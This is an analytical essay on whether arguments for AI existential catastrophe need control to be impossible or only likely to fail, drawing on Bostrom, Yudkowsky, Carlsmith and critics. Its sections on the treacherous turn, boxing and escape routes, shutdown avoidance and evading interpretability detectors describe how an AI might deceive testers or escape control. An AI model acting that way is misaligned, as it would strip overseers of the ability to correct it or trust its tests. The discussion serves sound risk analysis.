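# Does the argument for AI catastrophe need control to be impossible, or only likely to fail?

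## What the argument says about control, and how strongly it can say it

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Their arguments differ in detail, but most of them run through the same three steps:

1. People will build very capable AI.
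2. Control over that AI will fail.
3. The failure will be an existential catastrophe.

By "very capable" these writers usually mean something like the systems Carlsmith (2021) describes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion, and they plan with a realistic understanding of what power would do for them. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) combines the three steps into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a version for general readers, in which the middle step is a prediction that humans "won't figure out" how to make systems whose goals are compatible with human welfare.

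"Control will fail" can be a prediction, which leaves open whether control is possible. It can also mean that nobody could ever control such a system by any method. A theorem might conceivably settle that stronger claim, but the prediction depends on factors such as how good the methods are when the systems arrive and how carefully people use them.

### What control and catastrophe mean

"Control" has no settled meaning in this literature. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length tend not to define what people would lose. In many of the works they survey, losing control of an AI means only losing the ability to constrain or oversee what it does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, emphasizes making a machine's objectives agree with human values. Cappelen and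 colleagues distinguish "alignment," in which an AI's own goals keep it from destroying humanity, from "oversight," in which people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

The three-step argument needs a broad definition of control, as keeping an AI system's behaviour within what its human overseers intend, whether by shaping its goals, limiting what it can do, or correcting and stopping it. Carlsmith likewise treats an AI's objectives, capabilities and circumstances as things designers can try to control. The breadth matters because goal-shaping and restraint can substitute for each other. A system that nobody could restrain does no harm if it wants what its overseers want, and restraints prevent a system with hostile goals from doing harm for as long as they hold. Showing that restraint must fail is therefore not enough to show that control must fail.

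A control failure happens when an AI system acts against its overseers' intentions and they do not correct it in time. If an AI agent that maintains a company's servers starts copying passwords it shouldn't, but the operators notice within the hour and cut off its access, control has not failed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses a stricter notion, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where AI systems actively undermine it.

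Control also comes in degrees, as Chin and colleagues stress, and hardly anyone demands the maximum degree of it from any other technology. People fly because the chance of a crash is low enough for the purpose, though nobody can promise that an airliner will never crash. Control of an AI is likewise sufficient when its chance of failing over the relevant period is low enough for a given purpose, though not zero. Both the purpose and the period need to be stated. Carlsmith's argument runs to 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues want oversight to keep the risk low enough for humanity to survive "for many thousands of years". A method could be good enough until 2070 and still fall well short over the longer period.

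Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case. Another is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never again have a real say in what happens to them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from. The boundaries are disputed. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, would add a world in which people survive but their lives are barely worth living because AI systems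 have taken most of the resources.

Where the line falls affects the third step, which is a real step and not a restatement of the second. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), "strict" loss of control covers harm that no later action could ever undo, and "bounded" loss of control covers the less absolute cases. A control failure can be expensive, even deadly, and still belong to the bounded kind. It might also be harmless. Cappelen and colleagues imagine very intelligent systems that simply leave Earth without hurting anyone. Nobody would be controlling them, and nobody would be dead. (They doubt this would save humanity for long, since AI companies would go back to work and build systems that stay.)

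### Four strengths of the middle step

People who assert that control will fail may have any of four claims in mind.

| Claim about control | What it amounts to | What it supports, if the third step also holds |
|---|---|---|
| In-principle uncontrollability | No possible method could control a sufficiently advanced AI, however much time and skill people spent | Catastrophe is certain if people build such an AI and keep it running |
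| No perfect guarantee | No method can give assurance that control will never fail, for any input and at any time | Nothing about how likely catastrophe is |
| Likely control failure | The methods people will in fact have will probably fail | Catastrophe is likely if people build such an AI |
| Serious chance of failure | Those methods have a chance of failing that is too large to ignore | The risk deserves action |

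The claim that control is impossible in principle is the strongest. If no possible method works, then no method is guaranteed to work. If people also build an AI of this kind and keep it running, whatever methods they use will fail, so failure is probable and there is a serious chance of it. The condition matters because humanity could stay safe from an uncontrollable machine by never building it.

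If control is more likely than not to fail, there is a serious chance of failure, at least for anyone who would not dismiss those odds with a system this powerful. It does not follow that control is impossible in principle. A working method may exist that nobody finds in time, or someone may find one and a rushed competitor may not use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known proponents of the argument, hold roughly that control is possible in principle but likely to fail in practice.

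The lack of a guarantee that control will work does not imply that control is likely to fail, or even that there is a serious chance of failure. A method of control with a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever failing carries no perfect guarantee, yet it is excellent for almost any practical purpose. A guarantee also concerns what people can establish in advance, and an AI could behave exactly as intended for as long as it exists even if nobody could ever prove that it would. This bears on the undecidability proofs, which some writers cite as evidence against control. These theorems concern questions that no single procedure answers correctly for every program.

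The sentence "advanced AI cannot be controlled" causes a good deal of confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean that advanced AI cannot, even in principle, be kept safe enough, which is alarming. It can also mean only that nobody can guarantee its safety with no possibility of error, and nobody can guarantee that for airliners or dams either. A reader who accepts the second claim and then draws a conclusion that depends on the first has switched premises.

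### From the premise to the conclusion

Each conclusion in the table also depends on the third step. Even if control were certain to fail, catastrophe would be certain only if every such failure were catastrophic. The systems that leave Earth in peace are a counterexample, even if a far-fetched one.

Each of the three steps can be likely while catastrophe by this route is unlikely. If each step has a 60% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all three happen is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If the steps are equally probable, each needs a probability of about 80% before catastrophe by this route becomes more likely than not.

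The claim that the risk deserves action requires much less, and it may be the most common claim. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a legal article on states' duties to regulate AI, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) report that most experts who warn of an existential threat do not claim it is highly probable. According to the article, these experts argue that nobody can discount the risk because it is unclear. Druzin and colleagues base their case on the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental law that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delay where the harm may be irreversible. They also cite Bostrom's remark that even a small probability of existential catastrophe "could be highly practically significant".

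The lack of a guarantee of control does not show that the risk from AI is large enough to matter. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-trillion chance is equivalent to less than a hundredth of one death. Counting future generations would lower the threshold at which a risk matters, but some threshold would remain.

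Vredenburgh raises a difficulty even for risks that lie above it. In her reply to Cappelen and colleagues, she points out that applying the precautionary principle leads to different conclusions depending on which choices one assesses together. Suppose there are 200 releases of slightly more advanced AI systems, each adding a 0.05% chance of catastrophe. Each release may look like a good bet on its own, with large benefits and a tiny risk, but together they carry a risk of nearly 10%. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess the releases singly or together, and she doubts that politicians will assess them together. Her objection applies to the step from "there is a serious chance" to "therefore governments must act", not to the estimate of the risk. That step needs a further premise about whose decisions to assess, and over what period.

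### Probabilities inside a valid argument

An argument with "probably" in it can still be deductively valid, because validity requires only that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* explains, the premises of a valid argument can be uncertain, and validity alone then does not determine how certain the conclusion is.

Probability theory limits how uncertain a validly drawn conclusion can be. If a claim's uncertainty is one minus its probability, the conclusion's uncertainty can never be greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Three premises at 99% therefore give a conclusion with a probability of at least 97%. The rule soon stops being useful with weaker premises. At 80%, 30% and 50%, the uncertainties add up to 1.4, which sets no limit because uncertainty can't exceed 1 anyway.

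The remedy is to write the probabilities into the premises themselves:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(control fails, given built) × P(catastrophe, given failure)

Here "built" means that people build very capable AI, and "given failure" means given that they build it and control then fails. Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps, so the multiplication is exact even if the steps are not independent. An argument in this form is logically valid. If the three factors are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, the chance of catastrophe by this route must be 0.12. These numbers are illustrative and not based on evidence.

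Now hold the first and third factors where they are and change only the middle one.

| Chance that control fails, given that people build the AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 40% |
| 0.6 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 12% |
| 0.125 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% |
| One in a trillion | Four in ten trillion |

The reasoning is equally valid in every row. Even if control is certain to fail, the chance of existential catastrophe is 40%, because the other two factors lower it. For someone who thinks a 5% chance of existential catastrophe calls for drastic measures, a one-in-eight chance that control fails is enough. In the bottom row, where control merely lacks a guarantee, the argument is still valid but its conclusion is no cause for worry.

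The formula covers only one route to disaster, so its result is a lower bound on the total risk from AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts the "decisive" route, an overt takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which lesser AI-induced harms weaken economic and political structures until a shock causes a collapse. Some accumulative catastrophes might involve no control failure, if every system did what its overseers intended and the damage came from the systems' combined effects.

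Cappelen and colleagues state as their second premise that extremely powerful AI systems *will* destroy humanity, but they then assign probabilities to the ways this could turn out false. In their model humanity has four layers of protection: a scientific barrier to extremely powerful AI, a worldwide ban on it, alignment and oversight. They calculate the risk of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 90% chance of holding, the risk is 0.01%. At 50% it is 6.25%, and at 10% it is about 66%. Even the highest of these estimates assumes that alignment and oversight each have a 10% chance of working.

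The spread is so wide that the multiplication establishes little without evidence for its inputs. Cappelen and colleagues nonetheless think a risk below 5% is hard to defend. Suppose a barrier or a ban has at most an 80% chance of stopping extremely powerful AI from ever appearing. There is then at least a 20% chance that it appears, so keeping the overall risk under 5% requires at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight would save humanity. A one-in-four chance that both would fail is therefore enough for a pessimist to put the risk at 5% or more.

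## Bostrom and Yudkowsky: possible in principle, likely to fail in practice

Bostrom (2014) writes in the preface to *Superintelligence* that people could in principle build a superintelligence that would protect human values. He uses the term for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains. In practice, he writes, the problem of controlling it "looks quite difficult", and humanity probably gets only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would keep people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

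His middle step is therefore a prediction, and its strength depends on his premises and on the word "default".

### Bostrom's premises

The argument begins with an intelligence explosion. An AI that is good enough at AI research improves its own design, which makes it better at that research, and it soon goes from modest ability to superintelligence. The first system to get there might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Nobody could then correct it from outside, because courts and rival powers can restrain an agent only as long as it isn't far stronger than they are. The future would depend on whatever goals the system happened to have.

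Bostrom sees no reason to expect those goals to be kind. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might value human welfare, but it might equally value only calculating the digits of pi, and that kind is much easier to build. So unless its designers make a special effort, the first superintelligence may well have an arbitrary goal like this.

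Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. This is why he thinks even an AI that only calculates digits of pi could be dangerous. More computers would let it calculate more digits. People might switch it off, and it could use the resources they depend on and the atoms in their bodies.

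Bostrom writes that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike human ones, and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources without limit. The outcome "could easily" be rapid extinction. He says in the preface that he placed each such qualifier deliberately, so it is fair to read them literally. He concludes that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence, but immediately adds that the reasoning is incomplete. At that point in the book, he has not yet examined whether a project could prevent the system from gaining a decisive advantage, or could give it better goals.

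Bostrom argues that an AI's good behaviour in a closed test environment does not show that it is safe to release. A sufficiently intelligent AI with hostile goals would behave well there too, because good behaviour gets it released, and would act on those goals only once people could no longer stop it. He calls this the *treacherous turn*. It can also happen without long-planned deceit. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might do so by ordinary means for years, until it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

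The possibility of a treacherous turn takes away a source of reassurance, but it doesn't raise the earlier estimate of danger. Suppose an observer is 50% confident that an AI is friendly. A friendly AI would pass a test of friendliness 99% of the time, and an unfriendly one, which has every reason to pass, 98% of the time. After a pass, the observer should be 50.3% confident that the AI is friendly, which is barely more than before.

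Bostrom raises that estimate by arguing that a safe goal is hard to state. An AI with the goal of making people smile could paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins, an outcome he calls a *perverse instantiation*. Limited goals do not obviously help. An AI whose task is to make exactly one million paperclips can never be entirely certain that it has made them, so it has a reason to keep counting and inspecting them, and to keep building computing hardware to reduce its remaining doubt. Bostrom's claim is that people find it far easier to convince themselves they have a solution than to find one, "not that there is no possible way to avoid this failure mode".

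### What "default" means

A default outcome is what happens unless a countermeasure works. If a driver leaves a car on a steep hill, the default outcome is that it rolls down, yet nearly all cars parked on hills stay put, because drivers use the handbrake. A claim about the default therefore contains no estimate of how often things go wrong. That also requires the chance that a countermeasure works:

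P(control fails) = P(no countermeasure works) × P(control fails, given that none works)

Suppose control would fail 90% of the time without a countermeasure. If there is a 95% chance that some countermeasure works, the overall chance of failure is 4.5%. If there is only a 10% chance that one works, the overall chance of failure is 81%, even though the default failure rate is the same.

Bostrom gives neither number in this argument. In an interview from around the time of the book's release, posted on the Oxford Martin School's website, he said that the prospects depended partly on how many of the cleverest people worked on the problem, and he guessed that about six people in the world were then doing so. He said the prospects also depended on how hard the problem was, which nobody would know until somebody had solved it. He left open whether it was very difficult or "super-duper ultra difficult",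 which he would not have done if he believed control to be impossible.

Retellings can easily lose this qualification. An outline of Bostrom's book in the online magazine Quillette (2024) uses the phrase "The default outcome is (very likely) doom", whereas Bostrom uses the word "plausible". The outline also explains "orthogonal" as "at variance with" human goals, but Bostrom means only that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Both changes make his argument sound more confident than it is.

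### Restraining the system or choosing its goals

Bostrom describes the default outcome and then turns to countermeasures. He divides them into capability control, which limits what a superintelligence can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. He rates some of these methods much more favorably than others.

| Method | Idea | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Isolate the system physically and from networks | A useful extra, but human gatekeepers are not secure |
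| Incentives | Make cooperation the system's best option | Needs a balance of power, or an AI that trusts people to pay up |
| Stunting | Restrict its hardware or information | Too little is unsafe, and too much leaves ordinary software |
| Tripwires | Shut it down at signs of danger | Important during development, very doubtful against a full superintelligence |
| Direct specification | Write the rules or goals in code | May face insuperable obstacles |
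| Domesticity | Give it modest aims of limited scope | More feasible, with significant problems left |
| Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out what people would want | Very important and promising |
| Augmentation | Enhance a mind that already has acceptable motives | Not available for an AI built from scratch |

Bostrom is most sceptical about boxing, which means confining an AI to limit its contact with the outside world. A machine without robot arms might still generate radio waves by shuffling electrons around its circuits, so the designers need a metal cage around it. After blocking that route, they could not be sure they had found all the others. Anyone who talks to the machine is a further weakness, because it might persuade or trick them into letting it out. Cutting off all communication would make the system useless, and even observing it would break the isolation.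 An AI that expected engineers to study its power consumption, or the traces left after a shutdown, could choose its behaviour to influence them.

The philosopher David Chalmers concluded similarly in 2010 that truly leakproof confinement is either impossible or pointless. This is about as close as either he or Bostrom comes to claiming that control is impossible, and it applies only to confinement. Chalmers still thought it sensible to give early AI systems human-friendly values as well as possible, even without proof that the values would last. Bostrom likewise spends much of the rest of his book on how to choose and instil goals. Control could therefore still be possible if confinement fails, and neither philosopher argues that every way of choosing an AI's goals must fail.

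Even the verdict on boxing concerns whether it is guaranteed to work as much as how likely it is to work. Bostrom would keep physical confinement as one layer among several because he thinks it is easy to combine with other methods and unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. A box that would probably fail to contain a superintelligence could still hold a weaker system while designers work on that system's goals.

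The philosopher Gregor Betz's formal reconstruction, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), shows this structure by breaking the book into labelled claims and recording which of them support or attack which others. Three claims support the prediction of a takeover: a superintelligence would have the means to bring all resources on Earth under its control, its intelligence would not determine its goals, and it would want resources whatever its goals were. A further argument is that superintelligence within this century is a serious possibility. Together these support the thesis that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, with the word "default" in italics.

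Betz also uses the thesis as a premise in a second argument, adding that capability control is "ineffective and unreliable" against a superintelligence. It follows that motivation selection is the only method with a chance of avoiding the takeover, so people need to develop it. Giving researchers that task would make no sense if control were impossible in principle.

Betz's map is less qualified than Bostrom's book in a few places. Betz writes that a superintelligence "is likely to" take over all resources, while Bostrom writes that it "could easily" do so. Betz also equates existential catastrophe with extinction alone and dismisses capability control, which Bostrom keeps as an auxiliary measure. The map omits the treacherous turn, which is consistent with the book, where Bostrom uses it to rebut one safety measure and not to support his argument about the default outcome.

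### An early objection: which goal will it have?

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher then at Victoria University of Wellington, objected that Bostrom had conflated two claims. The first, which Agar (2016) grants in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, is that if a superintelligence formed the goal of driving humanity extinct, people could probably do little to prevent it. The second is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with that goal. In Agar's view, the stories about radio waves and gullible gatekeepers support the first claim but not the second, which is the one needed to justify delaying AI research.

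The objection succeeds against the boxing stories, in which the machine is hostile from the start and the question is whether it can be contained. But Bostrom's case for expecting hostile behaviour rests on orthogonality and instrumental convergence. It doesn't require anyone to build a machine that aims at extinction, since the pi-calculator would be enough. These theses leave open how probable such goals are once designers make a serious effort to avoid them, and Agar is right that the thought experiments give no figure for this.

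Agar's own forecast is optimistic. In January 2016, he supposes, nobody could build a battery that would take a car 600 kilometres on one charge, but engineers knew roughly where the solution would come from. He thinks control is like the battery problem, and unlike recovering a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the Cretaceous, which no existing technology suggests how to do. He expects machines to gradually acquire agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out in the world, and he expects the first machines with much agency to be friendly. His example of a machine without agency is Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but couldn't have planned a trip to any of the cities it named.

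The comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers can try again after a battery falls short of its target. Agar's confidence depends on a similar run of small, correctable failures in AI. Bostrom fears that the catastrophic failure will come without such a run, or after one from which people learned the wrong lesson. He imagines decades in which smarter self-driving cars have fewer accidents and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer, which is true until the systems become clever enough for a treacherous turn.

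Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky thinks control is impossible, and Agar accepts that the chance of an unfriendly superintelligence isn't zero. They disagree about how likely failure is.

### The risk as a variable

Bostrom's more recent work makes that explicit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive, and he treats the probability of catastrophe as an input that his models allow to vary. In the simplest model the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With a successful one, medicine keeps everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

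(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The 97% figure is a break-even point for one measure, the expected remaining lifespan of people already alive. It is not Bostrom's estimate of the danger, or the level of risk he thinks the world should accept. It also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy to only 60 years, the break-even point would be 33%. The model also leaves out future generations. In the preface to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that he set aside an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk.

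In his later models, the chance of catastrophe starts at values between 1% and 99% and falls as safety research proceeds. It falls fastest just after the first highly capable systems exist, because researchers can then study those systems directly, run them under constraints and raise their abilities slowly. Later, progress slows again. For many settings of the models, the best policy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. The models therefore assume that control is possible, since otherwise no amount of safety research could lower the risk.

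One of the models includes safety tests. The decision-maker starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, which average 50%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails 20% of the time. On these assumptions, passing one test lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, before counting any improvement in the system.

That is a far more informative test than the sandbox in *Superintelligence*, which friendly and unfriendly systems both pass. Bostrom writes that the tests usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% one and are better at picking out clearly terrible systems. But a treacherous system would pass despite being clearly terrible. The model assumes that researchers will have tests such a system cannot reliably game, perhaps because the tests examine its internal workings as well as its behaviour. Much of the disagreement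 between Bostrom and his most pessimistic colleagues is about whether researchers will have such tests.

### Near-certain doom without impossibility

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects control to fail almost certainly, but he denies that it is impossible. His 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" lists dozens of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. Before the list, he states that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He also doesn't claim that the problem is beyond ordinary human science, given a century and unlimited retries.

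Yudkowsky illustrates the textbook with an episode from machine learning. A neural network passes signals through many layers of simple units, each of which applies a fixed mathematical function to its input. For decades most researchers used a function called the sigmoid, which is fragile and hampers learning in networks with many layers. A much simpler function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, works far better. The better function was possible all along, but researchers took decades to find it, test it and spread the news. Yudkowsky fears that people will face superintelligence with alignment methods that are fragile like the sigmoid, before they have found the simple ones that work.

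Yudkowsky also doesn't ask for provable alignment, exact agreement with human values or certainty that an AI will not kill everyone. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He claims that developers are on course to miss even this unusually lenient standard, so objecting that perfect safety is an unreasonable demand does not answer his argument.

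Three features of the situation are supposed to take the probability of failure close to 1.

**The first critical try.** At some point, somebody will run the first AI capable of killing everyone. If it is misaligned, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Bostrom similarly remarks that the number of such failures in history will be either zero or one. Yudkowsky says that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first try. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has an independent 5% chance of success. Ninety attempts would give a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Ordinary science makes progress because it can try many times.

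Powerful computer chips are widely available and AI methods keep improving, so Yudkowsky expects that within about two years of the leading developer gaining the capability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If the leader holds back, that only delays the danger, and building a safe but weak system would not stop the next developer. Unless something intervenes, all six must keep their systems under control. Even if each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all six would succeed is only 53%. Yudkowsky concludes that the first successful developer must use its AI for a *pivotal use*, an act drastic enough to stop everyone else. His usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, which he offers to show how much power is required, not as a plan, and a system with that much power is itself dangerous.

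Developers can't train a system by letting it kill people and correcting it afterwards. They have to train it where mistakes are survivable and hope that its good behaviour carries over to conditions where they aren't. Yudkowsky expects many problems to show up only after the move to dangerous conditions, including the system strategizing internally to look aligned and fool the programmers. He reasons that if this problem appears about as early as the average one, roughly half the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear even later. Rapid gains in ability could then bring on many of them at once. He cites human evolution as the one known case. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but people invented contraception once general intelligence had produced advanced technology.

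The three features make one another worse. With unlimited time, researchers could study weak systems for generations before the critical try, and with unlimited retries they could put up with a poor match between training and reality. Yudkowsky thinks either a deadline or a single try would be a terrible challenge on its own by historical standards.

In much of the rest of the list, Yudkowsky argues against possible ways around the problem. Reading an AI's internal states might reveal that it is planning something terrible, but wouldn't show anyone how to build a powerful system that isn't. And if developers train a system until their detector finds no bad thoughts, they are partly training it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. An AI that accepts correction is also hard to build, because a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid a shutdown, which would keep it from reaching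 the goal. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't itself seek to be shut down. That failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't prove that no such formula exists, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is the book's thesis, and it applies to building superintelligence under anything like present conditions, though it sounds like a claim that control is impossible. According to Bostrom, they regard the arrival of superintelligence as "an almost certain doom" and call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms.

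Bostrom also notes that, although they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition. However outlandish, this suggestion shows that they don't mean the title to say control is impossible, because if they believed that, they would have no reason to enlist geniuses to find a method. They disagree here with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that control is impossible.

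The main difficulty for their view is that a hard problem and a single attempt don't make failure nearly certain. If the attempt has a 5% chance of success, doom is 95% likely; if it has a 60% chance, doom is 40% likely. Having only one attempt means nobody can make up for poor odds by trying again, but it doesn't show that the odds are poor.

Yudkowsky's own account of the difficulty makes the gap easier to measure. He thinks that anyone who gets as far as an AI that is less than roughly certain to kill everybody could probably bring the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. In other words, either developers lack a workable method and the risk is close to 100%, or they have one and it is small. Let *s* be the chance that they find such a method in time. The overall risk is then about

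(1 − *s*) × 100% + *s* × 5%

The total reaches 95% only if *s* is about 5% or lower. At *s* = 30% the total is 71.5%, which is appalling but far from certain. Anyone who is nearly certain of doom must therefore be nearly certain about the future of a research field, including whatever progress it makes with the help of increasingly capable AI.

Yudkowsky answers that the field is nowhere near success and couldn't recognise progress if it made any. In "AGI Ruin" he writes that even a billion dollars would mostly buy noise, because researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. This argument bears directly on *s*, but it is a judgement about the people working on alignment at a particular time, and he offers it without measurements. It may well support a low value of *s*, but holding *s* below 5% requires much more confidence in that judgement.

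Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree mainly about how much people can learn before the critical try. Bostrom's models include a burst of rapid safety progress once highly capable systems exist, as researchers probe them under constraints and increase their abilities step by step. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, and that they might deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour early to study it. But he argues that, for this to be enough, they would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the laboratory in the right form, and find solutions that still work in a much more capable system. He also doubts that there is a safe way to study anything substantially smarter than people, because letting people read its outputs could be enough for it to escape.

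The main question is therefore whether there is a range of abilities in which a system is advanced enough to reveal the important problems but can't yet win a conflict with its makers. If that range is wide and developers pass through it slowly, they get something close to retries and can learn from them before the first critical try. If it is narrow or missing, Yudkowsky is mostly right about the effects of his three features. In Bostrom's model, it is best never to launch a superintelligence if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work hardly reduces it.

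## Carlsmith's argument: a probability on every premise

Bostrom's book gives no figure for the chance that control fails, and Yudkowsky puts it close to 1. Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy when he wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the path to catastrophe into six premises. He gives each one a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Readers can then work out how much his conclusion depends on control and what a proof that control is impossible would add.

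Carlsmith's premises refer to APS systems, his term for AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Each of his credences after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| By 2070 | Credence | Why it is not higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems without agentic planning may do the same work |
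| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt a response first |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | People may still correct the problem after a trillion-dollar disaster |
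| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future anyway |

Multiplied together, the credences give the chance of catastrophe by this route:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises, such as one that begins when somebody builds an APS system out of scientific curiosity. He also warns that the estimate is unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new credences for the separate premises, so the calculations that follow use the 2021 figures.

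The premises roughly match the three factors of the formula given earlier, with premises 1 and 2 covering whether people build the systems, premises 3 to 5 covering control, and premise 6 covering what losing control would mean. Multiplying within each group gives 0.52 × 0.104 × 0.95. So even if APS systems are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong, Carlsmith's figures imply a 26% chance of a control failure that does a trillion dollars of damage and only about a 10% chance of one that disempowers humanity. If the 2022 increase came entirely from the control premises, an overall probability of catastrophe of 10% would correspond to about a 20% chance of disempowerment under the same conditions.

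Carlsmith claims that there is a serious chance control will fail on this scale, and he finds that "disturbingly substantive" risk alarming without claiming that failure is probable. His argument therefore doesn't need control to be impossible.

### The third premise compares two kinds of system

Premise 3 is that building an aligned APS system is much harder than building a misaligned one that somebody would want to deploy. This can be true even if building an aligned system is possible and not very hard.

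Suppose an aligned system takes ten years to develop, while a misaligned one that looks just as good takes two. Premise 3 is then true, even though alignment is achievable. Now suppose an aligned system takes fifty years, but every misaligned system visibly misbehaves during testing, for example by trying to steal money, so nobody wants to deploy it. Alignment is now harder, but premise 3 is false.

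Carlsmith is unsure about both sides of the comparison. Aligned systems might not be so hard to build, because training strongly against visible power-seeking could do much to align a system if people also keep some control over what it can do and where it operates. Misaligned systems might not be so easy to make attractive to deploy. A system could pretend to be aligned, but it would have to care about being deployed, expect to gain from it, and fool people who were looking for this kind of deception. But a misaligned system could also be deployed for other reasons. Its abilities might be so profitable that its makers overrate how well they can predict it, or a company might knowingly take the risk because a rival would otherwise get ahead.

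Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, is far more pessimistic, but he too reads the premise as a comparison. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he gives it 90% while denying that alignment must be uniquely difficult. He expects alignment to be hard enough that nobody achieves it between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless deployment. He would also give humanity much better odds if such systems arrived only after 2070. His 90% is therefore a claim about whether alignment will be solved in time, not whether it is possible.

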